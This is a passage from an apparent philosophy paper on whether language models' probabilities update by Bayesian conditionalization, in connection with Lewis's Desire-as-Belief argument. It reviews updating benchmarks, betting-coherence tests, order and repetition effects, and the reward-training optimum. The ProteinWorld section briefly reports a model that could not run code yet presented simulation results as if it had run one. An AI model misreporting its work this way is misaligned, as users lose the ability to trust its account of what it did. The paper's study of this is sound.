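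Discounting old flips is compatible with conditionalization. Someone who thinks a coin's bias may change should give recent flips more weight, and the bias did change in this experiment. But a discount factor of 0.31 gives almost no weight to any flip before the last two or three. It is hard to think of a sensible prior about coins that would justify this.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven instruction-tuned models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in conversations where each turn reported one more coin flip. They compared the models with an agent who starts out thinking every bias equally likely. After seven heads in ten flips, this agent gives the next flip a probability of 8/12, or about 0.67, of landing heads. The models usually moved in the right direction, and larger models distinguished the coins more clearly. But small models often stayed too close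 to 50%, while larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. The small models' answers could also change visibly when the same flips appeared in a single prompt instead of turn by turn. Samanta and colleagues conclude that the agreement with Bayes' rule that Gupta and colleagues found depends heavily on circumstances.

Large models do not always overreact. In *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*, Ilanyan and Jain elicited 1,084 beliefs from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 during two-player poker. They compared these with two posteriors, one based only on the cards and one based on the cards and the opponent's actions. The model's beliefs were slightly closer to the first. A model seems able to update too much on one kind of evidence and too little on another, so we could not infer how it updates on "A or good-A" from a general figure for its accuracy.

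### Updates measured against the model's own numbers

Imran and colleagues avoided the problem of the unknown prior by taking every quantity from the model. For the remark about social observers, the likelihood ratio is the probability the model gives the remark after Jane Austen's name divided by the probability it gives the remark after William Shakespeare's. By Bayes' rule, reading the remark should multiply the model's odds of Austen against Shakespeare by this ratio. Imran and colleagues made 6,460 such comparisons for each model, across ten subjects.

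The ten models in their table moved in the right direction in 64% to 76% of cases. The correlation between the actual and the prescribed changes ranged from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 to 0.74 for the 15-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5. But the correlation would be perfect even if every change were half as large as it should be, so they also measured the slope of the actual changes against the prescribed ones, both in logarithms. Perfect updating has a slope of 1, and the models' slopes ranged from 0.295 to 0.482, so all ten under-updated.

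For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the slope was 0.457. If this model gives a hypothesis a probability of 50% and then reads evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4, Bayes' rule would raise the odds from 1 to 4, a probability of 80%. With a slope of 0.457, the odds rise only to 4^0.457, or about 1.9, a probability of about 65%.

Imran and colleagues do not settle what causes the under-updating. They found lower slopes where the remarks were less probable as text, and they note that the remarks were much less probable than the names. Measurement may also exaggerate the effect. If incidental wording adds noise to the prescribed changes, the fitted slope falls below 1 even for a model that updates correctly. The largest model tested had only about 15 billion parameters, and all the models tested are now far behind the best.

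By a rough calculation, under-updating of this size would make the fall in credence that Lewis's argument relies on hard to detect in a language model. In the four-case example, "A or good-A" is certain if good-A is true and has a probability of 1/2 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Conditionalization raises the credence in good-A from 0.50 to 0.67, and learning A then returns it to 0.50. If the slope is 0.457 at both steps, and the three cases that the evidence allows have equal credence, the credence in good-A rises to 0.58 and then falls only to 0.54. The fall that contradicts Desire-as-Belief and Invariance therefore shrinks from 0.17 to less than 0.04. The discrepancy would still be larger in Russell and Hawthorne's version of the argument, which requires that learning "A or good-A" leave the credence in good-A unchanged, because here that credence rises by 0.08.

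A model's posteriors can also fit its own priors and likelihoods simply because its likelihoods are extreme. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeats a psychology experiment with GPT-4o and a Claude model. Both models, like the people in the original experiment, reported posteriors close to those Bayes' rule gives from their own priors and likelihoods. But 99% of GPT-4o's likelihood ratios and 96% of Claude's were infinite, because the models gave the evidence zero probability under the alternative hypothesis. In those cases Bayes' rule gives a posterior of 100% for any nonzero prior, and most of the reported posteriors were 95% or higher. A model can pass this test by reporting near-certainty every time, so the result is weak evidence of how it would revise a probability of 0.9.

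Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence into its beliefs. They measured how far each method deviated from Bayesian updating, which they call the information processing gap. Some methods gave nearly Bayesian updates, while others seemed to rely on a learned rule of thumb. The rule of thumb often led to better results on the task than exact Bayesian calculation. The researchers infer that the models' probabilities misdescribe the world, in which case exact updating would carry the mistakes forward.

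This separates accuracy from coherence, and Lewis's proof depends on coherence. It also means that whether a model's numbers fit conditionalization might depend on how the model is questioned, so anyone who applies the proof has to say which numbers are the model's credences.

### Working out a posterior in writing

Filbry and colleagues used both kinds of reference posterior and varied whether models could reason before answering. In one task, a game of Twenty Questions about animals, they asked the model how probable each answer was for each candidate animal, and multiplied these probabilities to get a posterior from the model's own numbers. They then compared it with the posterior the model gave when it judged each animal against all the answers at once.

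Their other task, ProteinWorld, uses invented proteins. The prompt contains the prior, the distribution of each protein's properties and the results of the experiments so far, so only one posterior is correct.

Filbry and colleagues found that models without reasoning made large errors in both tasks after only a few pieces of evidence. These errors cut the final success rate by at least 30% compared with an exact Bayesian agent. In a small ProteinWorld example, four proteins began equally likely. One measurement practically excluded two of them and favoured one of the other two by odds of about 29 to 1, so the correct posteriors for the remaining pair were 0.967 and 0.033. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B answered 0.643 and 0.357, or odds of 1.8 to 1. On the logarithmic scale that Imran and colleagues use, its update was only about a sixth of the correct size.

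With reasoning, the same model answered 0.967 and 0.033. It wrote the density formula, evaluated it for each protein, multiplied by the prior and divided by the total. It then rechecked the result at great length. The models' remaining mistakes on such problems were arithmetic errors or came from reaching the length limit before the last step. In Twenty Questions, reasoning also helped all three models that could use it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent with its own numbers for up to ten answers.

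The Twenty Questions result is closer to what Lewis's proof needs, because the probabilities come from the model. But the procedure is not pure conditionalization. The model could not list every animal at the start, so the researchers had it propose new candidates after each answer. This raised the probabilities of those animals from zero, which conditionalization never does.

A harder version of ProteinWorld has no formula for the posterior, so one has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for simulation without being told. In one example, it could not run code but described a simulation and reported results as if it had run one. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it oversimplified the problem. When they let it run code, it wrote a correct simulation and came close to the reference.

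| How the model worked | Chronocortin | Glycorectin | Luminase | Somatoplexin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 10% | 1% | 4% | 85% |
| Reasoning, told not to simulate | 55% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Reasoning and code | 37% | 21% | 15% | 27% |
| Reference posterior | 36% | 22% | 16% | 26% |

The zeros in the table are a serious mistake, because conditionalizing on later results can't undo them.

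Earlier researchers often assumed that models needed outside help with updating. Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* describes fine-tuning models to update, and Choudhury and colleagues had a program keep track of the probabilities. When Filbry and colleagues repeated the program-based approach with three recent reasoning models, it no longer consistently outperformed asking the model to do the whole procedure itself.

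### Betting against a model

Filbry and colleagues also checked whether models' stated probabilities were coherent by looking for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are fair by an agent's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 35% chance that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026 and, in a separate conversation, an 88% chance that it would not. A bookmaker could sell the model a bet on each outcome that pays $1 if it wins. The two bets would bring in $1.23, and the bookmaker would pay out exactly $1. The model also gave Russia a higher chance of controlling at least 75% of Donbas than at least 70%.

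Researchers tested three models on thirty scenarios. Ten scenarios paired an event with its negation, ten used a series of rising thresholds, and ten described the same event in two ways. When each question had its own conversation, the models' answers allowed a Dutch book in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and scenario type. Asking the questions in one conversation lowered the rate to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in thirty for Gemma 4 31B.

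The figures for separate conversations probably make the models look somewhat worse than they are. Even a small discrepancy counted as a failure, and the models chose their answers partly at random, so a model could fail by giving slightly different answers to the same question. One pair also asked whether courts would "block" or "strike down" some restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. Neither point explains a total of 123%, however.

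The figures for single conversations may overstate how coherent a model's credences were before anyone asked. A model that has just written 35% can use that answer to reply 65% to the opposite question. Filbry and colleagues suggest that models can apply the rules of probability but have no set of probabilities that persists across conversations. Applying Lewis's proof would require the model's credences in all four combinations of A and good-A, and asking for them in one conversation might create the coherence one hoped to measure.

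### Calculating a posterior and having one

ProteinWorld's prompts contain the prior and the likelihoods, so anyone who can do the calculation would reach the same answer. A good score shows that a model can calculate a posterior when asked, but not that its own probabilities change by conditionalization. Similarly, a student can calculate the right posterior in an exercise about an invented disease without changing her mind about any actual patient. For an update to count as conditionalization by the model, the starting probabilities must be the model's own, and the model must rely on the resulting ones in its other answers and choices.

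Lewis's proof applies only if the model's own probabilities change by conditionalization, because it compares the agent's own credence in good-A before and after she learns A. A credence she could have calculated from someone else's prior is irrelevant to the proof.

Calculating a probability in writing can still be a way of acquiring a posterior. A person who works out a probability on paper and then bets accordingly has changed her mind. One can therefore ask whether the probability a model calculates is consistent with its behavior elsewhere.

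Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked models for a probability and for decisions in separate prompts. The models saw a table of past cases and judged a new one, with different penalties for different mistakes. On the simplest tables, several leading models with reasoning, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made no errors that carried a penalty in either their probabilities or decisions. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 made substantially worse decisions than its stated probabilities implied. Even when the researchers gave it the probabilities, it chose the best action only 87% to 90% of the time. Sun and colleagues do not assume that a reported probability is what the model believes. Some decisions may be better than the reported probability would justify, which suggests that they could reflect a different belief.

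The film ratings in *BayesBench* give another reason for doubt. The models read fifty ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then judged which type the user was and how the user would rate one more film. Under the rules of probability, the forecast for the film is an average of the forecasts for each type, weighted by that type's probability. Samanta and colleagues measured the distance from the Bayesian answer on a scale from 0 to 100. From the smallest Llama to the largest, the distance for the user's type fell from 61 to 45, but the distance for the new rating rose from 28 to 53. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the reference used full distributions of ratings, whereas the models saw only averages. But every model had the same handicap, so it doesn't readily explain why larger models identified the type better and predicted the rating worse. Lewis's proof requires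 that learning one proposition change the credences in all related propositions together.

A model might also have a better posterior than the one it states. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the beliefs models state during games with beliefs read from their internal states. In the early rounds, the internal beliefs followed Bayes' rule much more closely than the stated ones, but Bayesian updating got worse as the games went on. According to *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), the beliefs models report can leave out information that affects their decisions. The paper also notes that a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that break the rules of probability, so an incoherent set of answers could still be a set of credences.

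The difference between a stated number and an answer probability matters for the 0.9 on "Yes". Suppose a reasoning model calculates a 90% chance that telling the sister would be good, and then answers "Yes". If it reasons the same way each time, it will almost always answer "Yes", so the probability of that answer is close to 1. If the user adds that the sister is in hospital and the model now calculates 60%, it may still answer "Yes" almost every time. The stated number has then changed as Bayes' rule requires, but the answer probability has hardly changed. The near-exact posteriors with reasoning that Filbry and colleagues and Sun and colleagues report are stated numbers, so they don't directly support treating the probability of an answer as a credence that conditionalizes.

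Few of these tests involve anything like good-A. The closest is another part of *BayesBench*, which uses a hundred posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Models received the facts of each case step by step, either in a neutral account or in conversation with a simulated version of the poster, and estimated the probability that the forum had judged the poster at fault. They gave lower probabilities in conversation, especially early on, although the underlying facts were the same. Larger models corrected much of this as more facts came in. The test had no Bayesian posterior for comparison. But someone who asks a chatbot about their own sister is also a party to the case. If the same bias affects the answer, the change in probability after their message would combine an update on the facts with a shift in their favour.

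## Tests of order, repetition and consistency across contexts

Researchers can also test how a model updates by checking whether its probabilities are consistent with one another, which doesn't require working out a correct posterior. Lewis's proof depends on coherence, so such tests seem well suited to it. But the best-known one assumes that the order of the evidence doesn't affect what one should expect next, and an agent can conditionalize perfectly without making that assumption.

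### The martingale test

Suppose a drug trial has results for 50 of its 100 patients, and the order in which the doctors see the patients has nothing to do with who recovers. A forecaster who gives patient 51 a 60% chance of recovery should give patient 100 the same chance, because she knows nothing that distinguishes the two. More generally, if the observations are exchangeable, as they are here, then for every outcome z and every later position n + k,

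P(observation n + 1 is z, given the first n) = P(observation n + k is z, given the first n).

In 2024, Falck and colleagues tested a form of the martingale property that compares a language model's forecasts for the next patient and for a later one. The model generates results for the patients in between and then forecasts the later patient's result. Averaged over many such continuations, this forecast should equal the forecast for the next patient, because the generated results add no new information.

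Three experiments tested models that are now several generations old. In the first, the models were given 50 flips of a biased coin and continued the list. Over 25 further flips, most models stayed within the range that chance would produce in an exact Bayesian forecaster, though GPT-4 did not for two of the three coins. Over 100 further flips, more of the models left this range. In the second experiment, the models continued a list of 100 numbers drawn from a bell curve, and every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the Bayesian range. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both failed the third, which used sentences about 80 patients, some of whom had a symptom that raised the chance of a disease from 30% to 70%.

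Falck and colleagues also checked whether a model's uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank as fast as Bayesian updating requires when the list of flips grew. They measured this uncertainty by how much the share of heads varied across continuations. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was also overconfident when given only a few flips. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian rate.

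Long continuations make the test harder to pass. If a model has a 1% chance of losing track of the task at each step, it has a 63% chance of losing track at least once in 100 steps. For this reason, Falck and colleagues relied mostly on short continuations and removed outliers.

### A forecaster who expects order to matter

Falck and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a model that fails the test is "not following any reasonable notion of probabilistic conditioning". A weather forecaster provides a counterexample. Suppose she is certain that the chance of sun is 0.9 on the day after a sunny day and 0.4 on the day after a rainy one (a two-state Markov chain). If today, Friday, is sunny, her credence in sun is 0.9 for Saturday, 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.85 for Sunday and 0.825 for Monday, and it approaches 0.8 for later days.

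These forecasts differ from day to day, so she fails the martingale test even though she conditionalizes perfectly. If Saturday is rainy, her credence in a sunny Sunday drops from 0.85 to 0.4, which is her earlier credence in a sunny Sunday given a rainy Saturday.

The law of total probability allows this because it compares forecasts for the same day. Her present credence in a sunny Sunday must equal the credence she expects to have after learning about Saturday, and both are 0.85. A language model's string probabilities satisfy this law by construction, so no model could fail a test of it that used those probabilities exactly. The martingale test instead compares forecasts for different positions in a list, so a failure shows that the forecasts are not exchangeable.

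Such forecasts could be reasonable. Some of the coin flips in the model's training data were probably invented by people, who tend to avoid long runs, and a model that gives some probability to the list being invented should expect more alternation. Falck and colleagues could fairly criticize the forecasts, because their data really were exchangeable and a good forecaster should notice this after 50 or 100 observations, but a forecaster who starts with a poor prior can still conditionalize on what she sees. Passing the test doesn't show much about learning either, because a model that always gave heads a probability of 0.5 would pass.

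A failure matters even less for Lewis's proof, which never assumes that an agent's expectations are exchangeable. The proof's A and "A or good-A" are two different propositions, not two results in a series.

### Drift under repeated answering

Kim and colleagues looked for the same kind of drift in a more ordinary task. They had Llama 3.1 8B answer one multiple-choice question repeatedly in a single context and computed the exact probability of each option at every step. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then levelled off.

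Two remedies reduced the early drift. One was to begin the context with a few answers that the model had given in separate, fresh contexts. The other was to fine-tune the model to make its early forecasts match its later ones. Fine-tuning on one set of questions helped on all three sets that Kim and colleagues tried.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent belief from the beginning but cannot reach it immediately. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. Without the starting answers, the option the model favoured over a long run of answers was correct for only 50% of the commonsense questions, compared with 78% when it answered each question once in the normal way. If the distribution it settled into were its real belief, the model would know much less than its first answers suggest. It seems more likely that its earlier answers misled it.

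The average probability of an answer can also stay the same while the probability within a conversation changes a lot. For example, a model might answer "Yes" to the question about the sister with probability 0.9 and then repeat whatever it wrote first. The average probability of "Yes" stays at 0.9 at every step, and the sequence is even exchangeable, because the only possible lists are all "Yes" and all "No". But in each conversation the model goes from 0.9 to certainty of "Yes" or certainty of "No" without learning anything about the sister. Kim and colleagues accept that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference.

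*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for drift in a choice that the model had not written down. The model had to choose one of ten numbers or objects in secret and answer yes-or-no questions about it. After each turn, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, which one it had chosen. The answer changed at least once in nearly every game, and for GPT-4o it changed in 43% of turns with numbers and 23% with objects. Luo and colleagues describe this as a shift in the model's beliefs, but the context contained no record of a choice, so the model may never have made one. When the choice did appear in the context, the drift disappeared.

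### The order of examples

Shuffling the examples in a prompt often changes a model's predictions, even when their order carries no information. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that this rules out exact Bayesian prediction for exchangeable data, and ask how much accuracy the model loses by it. They measure the distance of a forecast from the Bayesian one by the number of extra bits one would need, on average, to record the next observation using that forecast. They prove that

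average distance of the forecasts from single orders = distance of the averaged forecast + a gain that is never negative.

For example, suppose the Bayesian forecast for heads is 0.6, and a model assigns heads a probability of 0.5 with the flips in one order and 0.7 with them in another. Each of the model's forecasts is about 0.03 bits from the Bayesian one, but their average is exactly 0.6.

In the experiments, Qwen 2.5 7B read 256 results, each a 0 or a 1, and predicted the next. With the results in a single order, its forecast was 0.020 bits from the Bayesian one, or an error of about 0.04 in the probability. Averaging over different orders reduced the distance to about 0.002 bits. The two figures measure the distance in opposite directions, but this matters little for distances this small. The 14-billion-parameter version was about twice as close in both cases.

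The evidence that models are Bayesian is how close the averaged forecasts come to the Bayesian estimate, not the fact that averaging improves them. The theorem holds for any target that ignores order, so averaging would also bring the forecasts closer, on the whole, to a very bad target. Chlon and colleagues also compare the forecasts with those of a forecaster who predicts the observed frequency, and so gives an outcome no chance until it has occurred. After four results, the averaged forecasts were clearly closer to the Bayesian estimate than to the observed frequency, but after 256 results the two standards were too similar to distinguish.

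They also found that much of the order dependence comes from how a transformer marks each token's position. When they renumbered the positions so that every example started from the same number, the variance between orders fell by a factor of about 21. The same change ruined the model's predictions in a task where the first example mattered. They also trained small transformers without position markers, and these gave the same forecast for every order, up to rounding error.

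In practice, reordering examples can have a modest effect. On 1,200 exam questions, each with eight worked examples in the prompt, the probability of the correct answer varied across orderings with an average standard deviation of 0.016, and the model's top answer usually stayed the same.

### Learning the same propositions in a different order

Russell and Hawthorne's theorems use commutativity, which means that an agent ends up in the same state whichever of two propositions she learns first. This is a condition on how she updates, whereas exchangeability is a condition on what she expects to observe. The weather forecaster's expectations are not exchangeable, since on Friday her credence is 0.09 that Saturday will be sunny and Sunday rainy, but only 0.04 that Saturday will be rainy and Sunday sunny. Her updates still commute. Once she has learned that Saturday is sunny and that Sunday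 is rainy, her credence in a sunny Monday is 0.4, whichever she learned first.

A test of commutativity has to present the same propositions in different orders. A list that reads only "sunny, rainy" identifies each day by its position, so reversing the list changes what a reader learns. Shuffled examples in a prompt are likewise different evidence for anyone who thinks that order matters. Writing "Saturday is sunny" and "Sunday is rainy" in both orders keeps the propositions the same.

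Shuffling passages of text comes closer to this, because a passage's content does not normally depend on its position. In *Predictable Compression Failures*, Chlon, Karim and Awada (2026) tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 3,059 questions, each with 3 to 60 short passages of evidence. The probability of the answer varied across sixteen orders of the passages, and the variation grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages. Averaging over orders helped Qwen 2 about ten times as much as Llama 3.1, so sensitivity to order differs greatly even between models of similar size. These figures may understate the effect of a full shuffle, since each passage moved only within its own part of the prompt.

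*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) isolates the effect of position by placing one piece of evidence at four different points among nine neutral ones. In several of the models tested, that piece moved the model's stated belief further when it came first. Written reasoning reduced this bias in Qwen3, but only by about 12% in the odds.

The most direct test of commutativity comes from Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*. Their models faced arithmetic problems such as 4 × 28 + 15, which equals 127, and then read a message from a user or a calculator that proposed an answer, perhaps 137. According to Bayes' rule, the log odds between two answers after the message are the earlier log odds plus a term for the message. Kawada and Kellis found that the models gave the earlier log odds a weight w below 1, between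 0.20 and 0.65 in the nine models they tested on arithmetic:

new log odds = w × old log odds + term for the message.

If each message has this effect, the second message also reduces the influence of the first, so order matters. Suppose w is 0.5, two answers start out equally probable, and one message adds 2 to the log odds of the first answer while another subtracts 2. A Bayesian would give the first answer a probability of 50% in either order. The model ends with log odds of 0.5 × 2 − 2 = −1, a probability of 27%, if the favourable message comes first, and log odds of +1, a probability of 73%, if it comes last. The formula also implies that a message moves the odds between answers it does not mention closer to even. With w at 0.5, odds of 9 to 1 between two such answers would shrink to 3 to 1, whereas the Bayesian formula would not change them.

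To test this, Kawada and Kellis showed each model two messages in both orders. Later messages influenced the models more, though the effect was smaller than the formula predicts. So these models violate commutativity, at least for claims about the answer to a sum. A second message that agreed with the first added less than the first had.

The models may still be conditionalizing on what they read. *Lectures on Probability, Entropy, and Statistical Physics* (2008) explains that Bayesian updating commutes because the result of one experiment does not make the result of another obsolete, and that we should not expect it to commute when one piece of information supersedes another. Later messages in a conversation often correct earlier ones. A reader who treats them as corrections has good reason to give them more weight, and she is conditionalizing on the whole text, including its order. This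 explanation is weaker for the low values of w, because Kawada and Kellis also found them after a single message, when there was no earlier one to correct.

### Repeated evidence

An agent who conditionalizes also doesn't change its credences when it learns the same proposition a second time. Kawada and Kellis tested this by repeating a calculator's message word for word. The models largely disregarded the repeat but took account of a different second message. Their updating was therefore close to idempotent for exact repetition.

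Whether a repeated message should have an effect depends on what the reader takes it to report. If someone runs an unreliable calculator twice, the second result is new evidence, but a copy of the first result is not. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, tested whether recent models respect this difference. The models judged a yes-or-no question from six reports, three from each of two sources, and each report was 65% likely to be correct. A source's three reports had independent errors in some cases, were exact copies in others, and were partly dependent in the rest. The prompt gave the details needed to calculate the right answer. If both answers start out equally probable, three independent reports that agree should raise the probability of the answer they support to 0.86, but three copies should raise it only to 0.65.

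When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol appear to have been almost exactly right without help. An instruction to count each source only once made their answers worse, by almost exactly the amount expected of a perfect Bayesian who obeyed it. When the reports were copies, the same instruction improved the answers of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. The size of the improvement implies that its unaided answers had a root-mean-square error of at least 0.17, which suggests that it had counted copies as new evidence.

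Paraphrases may cause more trouble than exact copies. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) cites a finding by Naphade that paraphrases of one piece of support can outweigh genuinely distinct support. A paraphrase expresses the same proposition, so a model could pass a test with exact repeats and still violate idempotence for propositions.

None of these experiments combined a factual claim with a claim about whether its truth would be good, which is the case that matters for Russell and Hawthorne's argument against Good News. The argument's crucial step is that A adds nothing when repeated after good-A. One could test this by giving a model "She will hear about it" and then "It would be good if she heard", with and without repeating the first sentence, and asking the same further questions each time. The results might depend on English usage as well as on belief,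 because the two sentences sound odd in that order, as though the speaker had forgotten that the matter was settled, but natural in the reverse order.

### Related questions and the probability axioms

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested whether a model's answers are consistent with one another when it receives no new evidence. They used 160 short texts, each with exactly one of three labels. For instance, a statement could follow from a passage, contradict it, or do neither. For each label, they asked in separate requests whether it applied, whether it did not apply, and whether one of the other two applied. They compared Qwen3.8-27B, which had to answer without reasoning, with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text.

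The probability that a label applies and the probability that it does not should add up to 1. Jev's totals were off by 0.064 on average, about five times what random variation between identical requests would produce. Qwen's were off by 0.293 when the researchers used the probabilities of its answer tokens, and by 0.122 when Qwen stated the probability as a number. Totals from the answer tokens tended to be below 1, and those from the stated numbers above 1. For 196 of the 480 pairs of questions, the answer-token probabilities made "No" the more likely answer both to a statement and to its negation.

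The probabilities of the three labels should also add up to 1. On average, Jev's added up to 1.14 and those from Qwen's answer tokens to 0.71. Putting all the questions about a text into one request did not make Jev's probabilities more coherent, although asking related questions in one conversation did help in the betting tests.

Some of this may be sensitivity to wording, since Jev's answers also differed by 0.060 on average between two descriptions of the same event, "not this label" and "one of the other two". The model gets no new information between questions, so these failures are not failures to conditionalize.

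However, they make it unclear what conditionalization would require. For the label that a statement follows from a passage, the average probability of Qwen's answer tokens was 0.11 for the label and 0.42 for its negation. The model's credence in the label could therefore be 0.11 or 1 − 0.42 = 0.58. If the model then read evidence twice as probable when the label applies as when it does not, conditionalization would raise a credence of 0.11 to about 0.20 and a credence of 0.58 to about 0.73.

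## What fine-tuning changes in the probabilities and their updates

Most of the numbers in these tests are forecasts, such as the chance that a coin lands heads or that a label applies. The 0.9 on "Yes" is different because training on people's ratings has shaped it. If such training succeeded completely, the 0.9 would be neither the desirability of the answer nor a credence that the answer is good.

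### The optimum of reward training

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the reference model's probability for a response y, q(y) the tuned model's probability for it, and r(y) its reward. With the usual penalty for moving away from the reference model, developers train the tuned model to maximize

average reward − β × average of log(q(y) / p(y)),

where both averages are over the responses that the tuned model writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from p. It is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart, and the positive number β sets how much this costs.

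To find the best q, let Z be the sum over all responses of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β), where exp(x) means e to the power x, and consider the distribution

q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the first formula, p(y) cancels and we are left with

β log Z − β × average of log(q(y) / q\*(y)).

The first term doesn't depend on q. The second average is another divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals q\*, so q\* is the only optimum. Two recent papers on training methods build on this classical result: *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (Cohen, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) and *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026).

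The formula for q\* has the same form as Bayes' rule. Let G be the event that the response is good, and suppose that

P(G given y) = exp((r(y) − r_max)/β),

where r_max is the highest reward that any response to the prompt can get. The best response then has a value of 1 and every worse response has less. By Bayes' rule, P(y given G) is p(y) × P(G given y) / P(G). The factor exp(−r_max/β) occurs in both P(G given y) and P(G), so it cancels, and what remains is q\*(y). A perfectly tuned model is therefore the reference model conditioned on G.

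Suppose that the reference model has only four responses to the question about the sister.

| Response | Reference probability | P(G given response) | Product | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.360 | 0.900 |
| "Yes, but tell her in person" | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.030 | 0.075 |
| "I can't advise on family matters" | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| "No" | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.010 |
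| Total | 1.00 | | 0.400 | 1.000 |

The products add up to P(G), which is 0.4, and dividing each product by 0.4 gives the tuned probability. The tuned probability of "Yes", 0.9, is P("Yes" given G), the probability that the response is "Yes" assuming it is a good one. The value of "Yes", 0.8, is the reverse conditional probability, P(G given "Yes"). The best of the four responses has a tuned probability of only 0.075 because the reference model rarely produces it. If the reference model had already given "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and all four responses had the same reward, the tuned probability of "Yes" would also be 0.9.

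For some rewards, G has a clear meaning. To adapt a model to mathematical problems, Cohen and colleagues use a reward of zero for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. P(G given y) is then 1 or 0 whatever β is, and G is the event that the answer is correct. The more usual reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. P(G given y) for a wrong answer is then exp(−1/β), which is about 0.14 if β is 0.5. At the optimum for that β, a model that used to solve a problem 40% of the time would solve it 83% of the time. With this reward, G is no longer the event that the answer is correct, because a wrong answer still has some probability of counting as good, and that probability depends on β.

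The scale of these values is also partly a convention. Replacing r_max with any higher number would shrink P(G) and every P(G given y) by the same factor and leave the tuned model unchanged. Training therefore fixes only the ratios between the values, whereas Desire-as-Belief depends on their sizes, because it equates a desirability with a credence. Hájek and Pettit similarly observe that a person's preferences have several equally good numerical representations, and that even if Desire-as-Belief holds on one of them, it fails on others.

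### One event instead of many propositions

In a perfectly tuned model, then, we can write V(y) = P(G given y), with the same event G for every response. Under Desire-as-Belief, each proposition A instead has its own good-A, and V(A) is the unconditional credence in good-A. G can't serve as good-A for every response, because P(G) is a single number, 0.4, while the values in the table range from 0.01 to 1.

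Hájek and Pettit quote a passage in which Lewis splits Desire-as-Belief into two equations:

- V(A) = P(good-A given A)
- P(good-A given A) = P(good-A)

He blames the second equation, independence, for the trouble. If we let G stand in for good-A, a perfectly tuned model satisfies the first equation and violates the second. It also has to violate the second if training is to have any effect. Dividing Bayes' rule by p(y) gives

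q\*(y) / p(y) = P(G given y) / P(G).

If G were independent of every response, the right-hand side would always be 1 and the tuned model would be identical to the reference model. Training makes better-than-average responses more probable, so G never met the independence condition that Lewis's proof derives and then refutes.

A defender of Desire-as-Belief could still add a separate proposition for each response. Take the refusal to advise, which has a reference probability of 0.12 and a value of 0.05. Let good-refusal be a proposition that is independent of whether the model refuses and has a credence of 0.05. Desire-as-Belief then holds for the refusal at the start. But if an agent with these credences learns "the response is a refusal or good-refusal" and conditionalizes, her credence in good-refusal rises to 0.05 / 0.164, or about 0.30, while the value of refusing stays at 0.05. Lewis's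 argument applies to these propositions just as it applies to a person's. But reward training gives no reason to add them, since it uses only the rewards of responses and would produce the same tuned model without them.

The tuned model does satisfy the conditional thesis, which Price (1989) used against Lewis's argument in *Defending desire-as-belief*. Lewis called a thesis of this kind "Desire by Necessity", and on Campbell's reconstruction it relies on a single objective good. G resembles this good in that the model's opinions do not affect it. But G comes from a reward that one developer chose, and a developer with different raters would have trained the model on a different G, so G is a shared standard only within one training process.

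In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) defends a similar thesis, that a rational person desires things to a degree equal to their expected goodness. He argues that this is consistent with decision theory and that both Humeans and their opponents should accept it, though neither side needs Desire-as-Belief. In the table, the two theses agree if we treat P(G given y) as the degree to which y is good. For example, let A be the proposition that the response begins with "Yes". The first two rows make A true, and their average value, weighted by reference probability, is (0.36 + 0.03) / 0.48, or about 0.81. This is both the expected goodness of the response given A and P(G given A).

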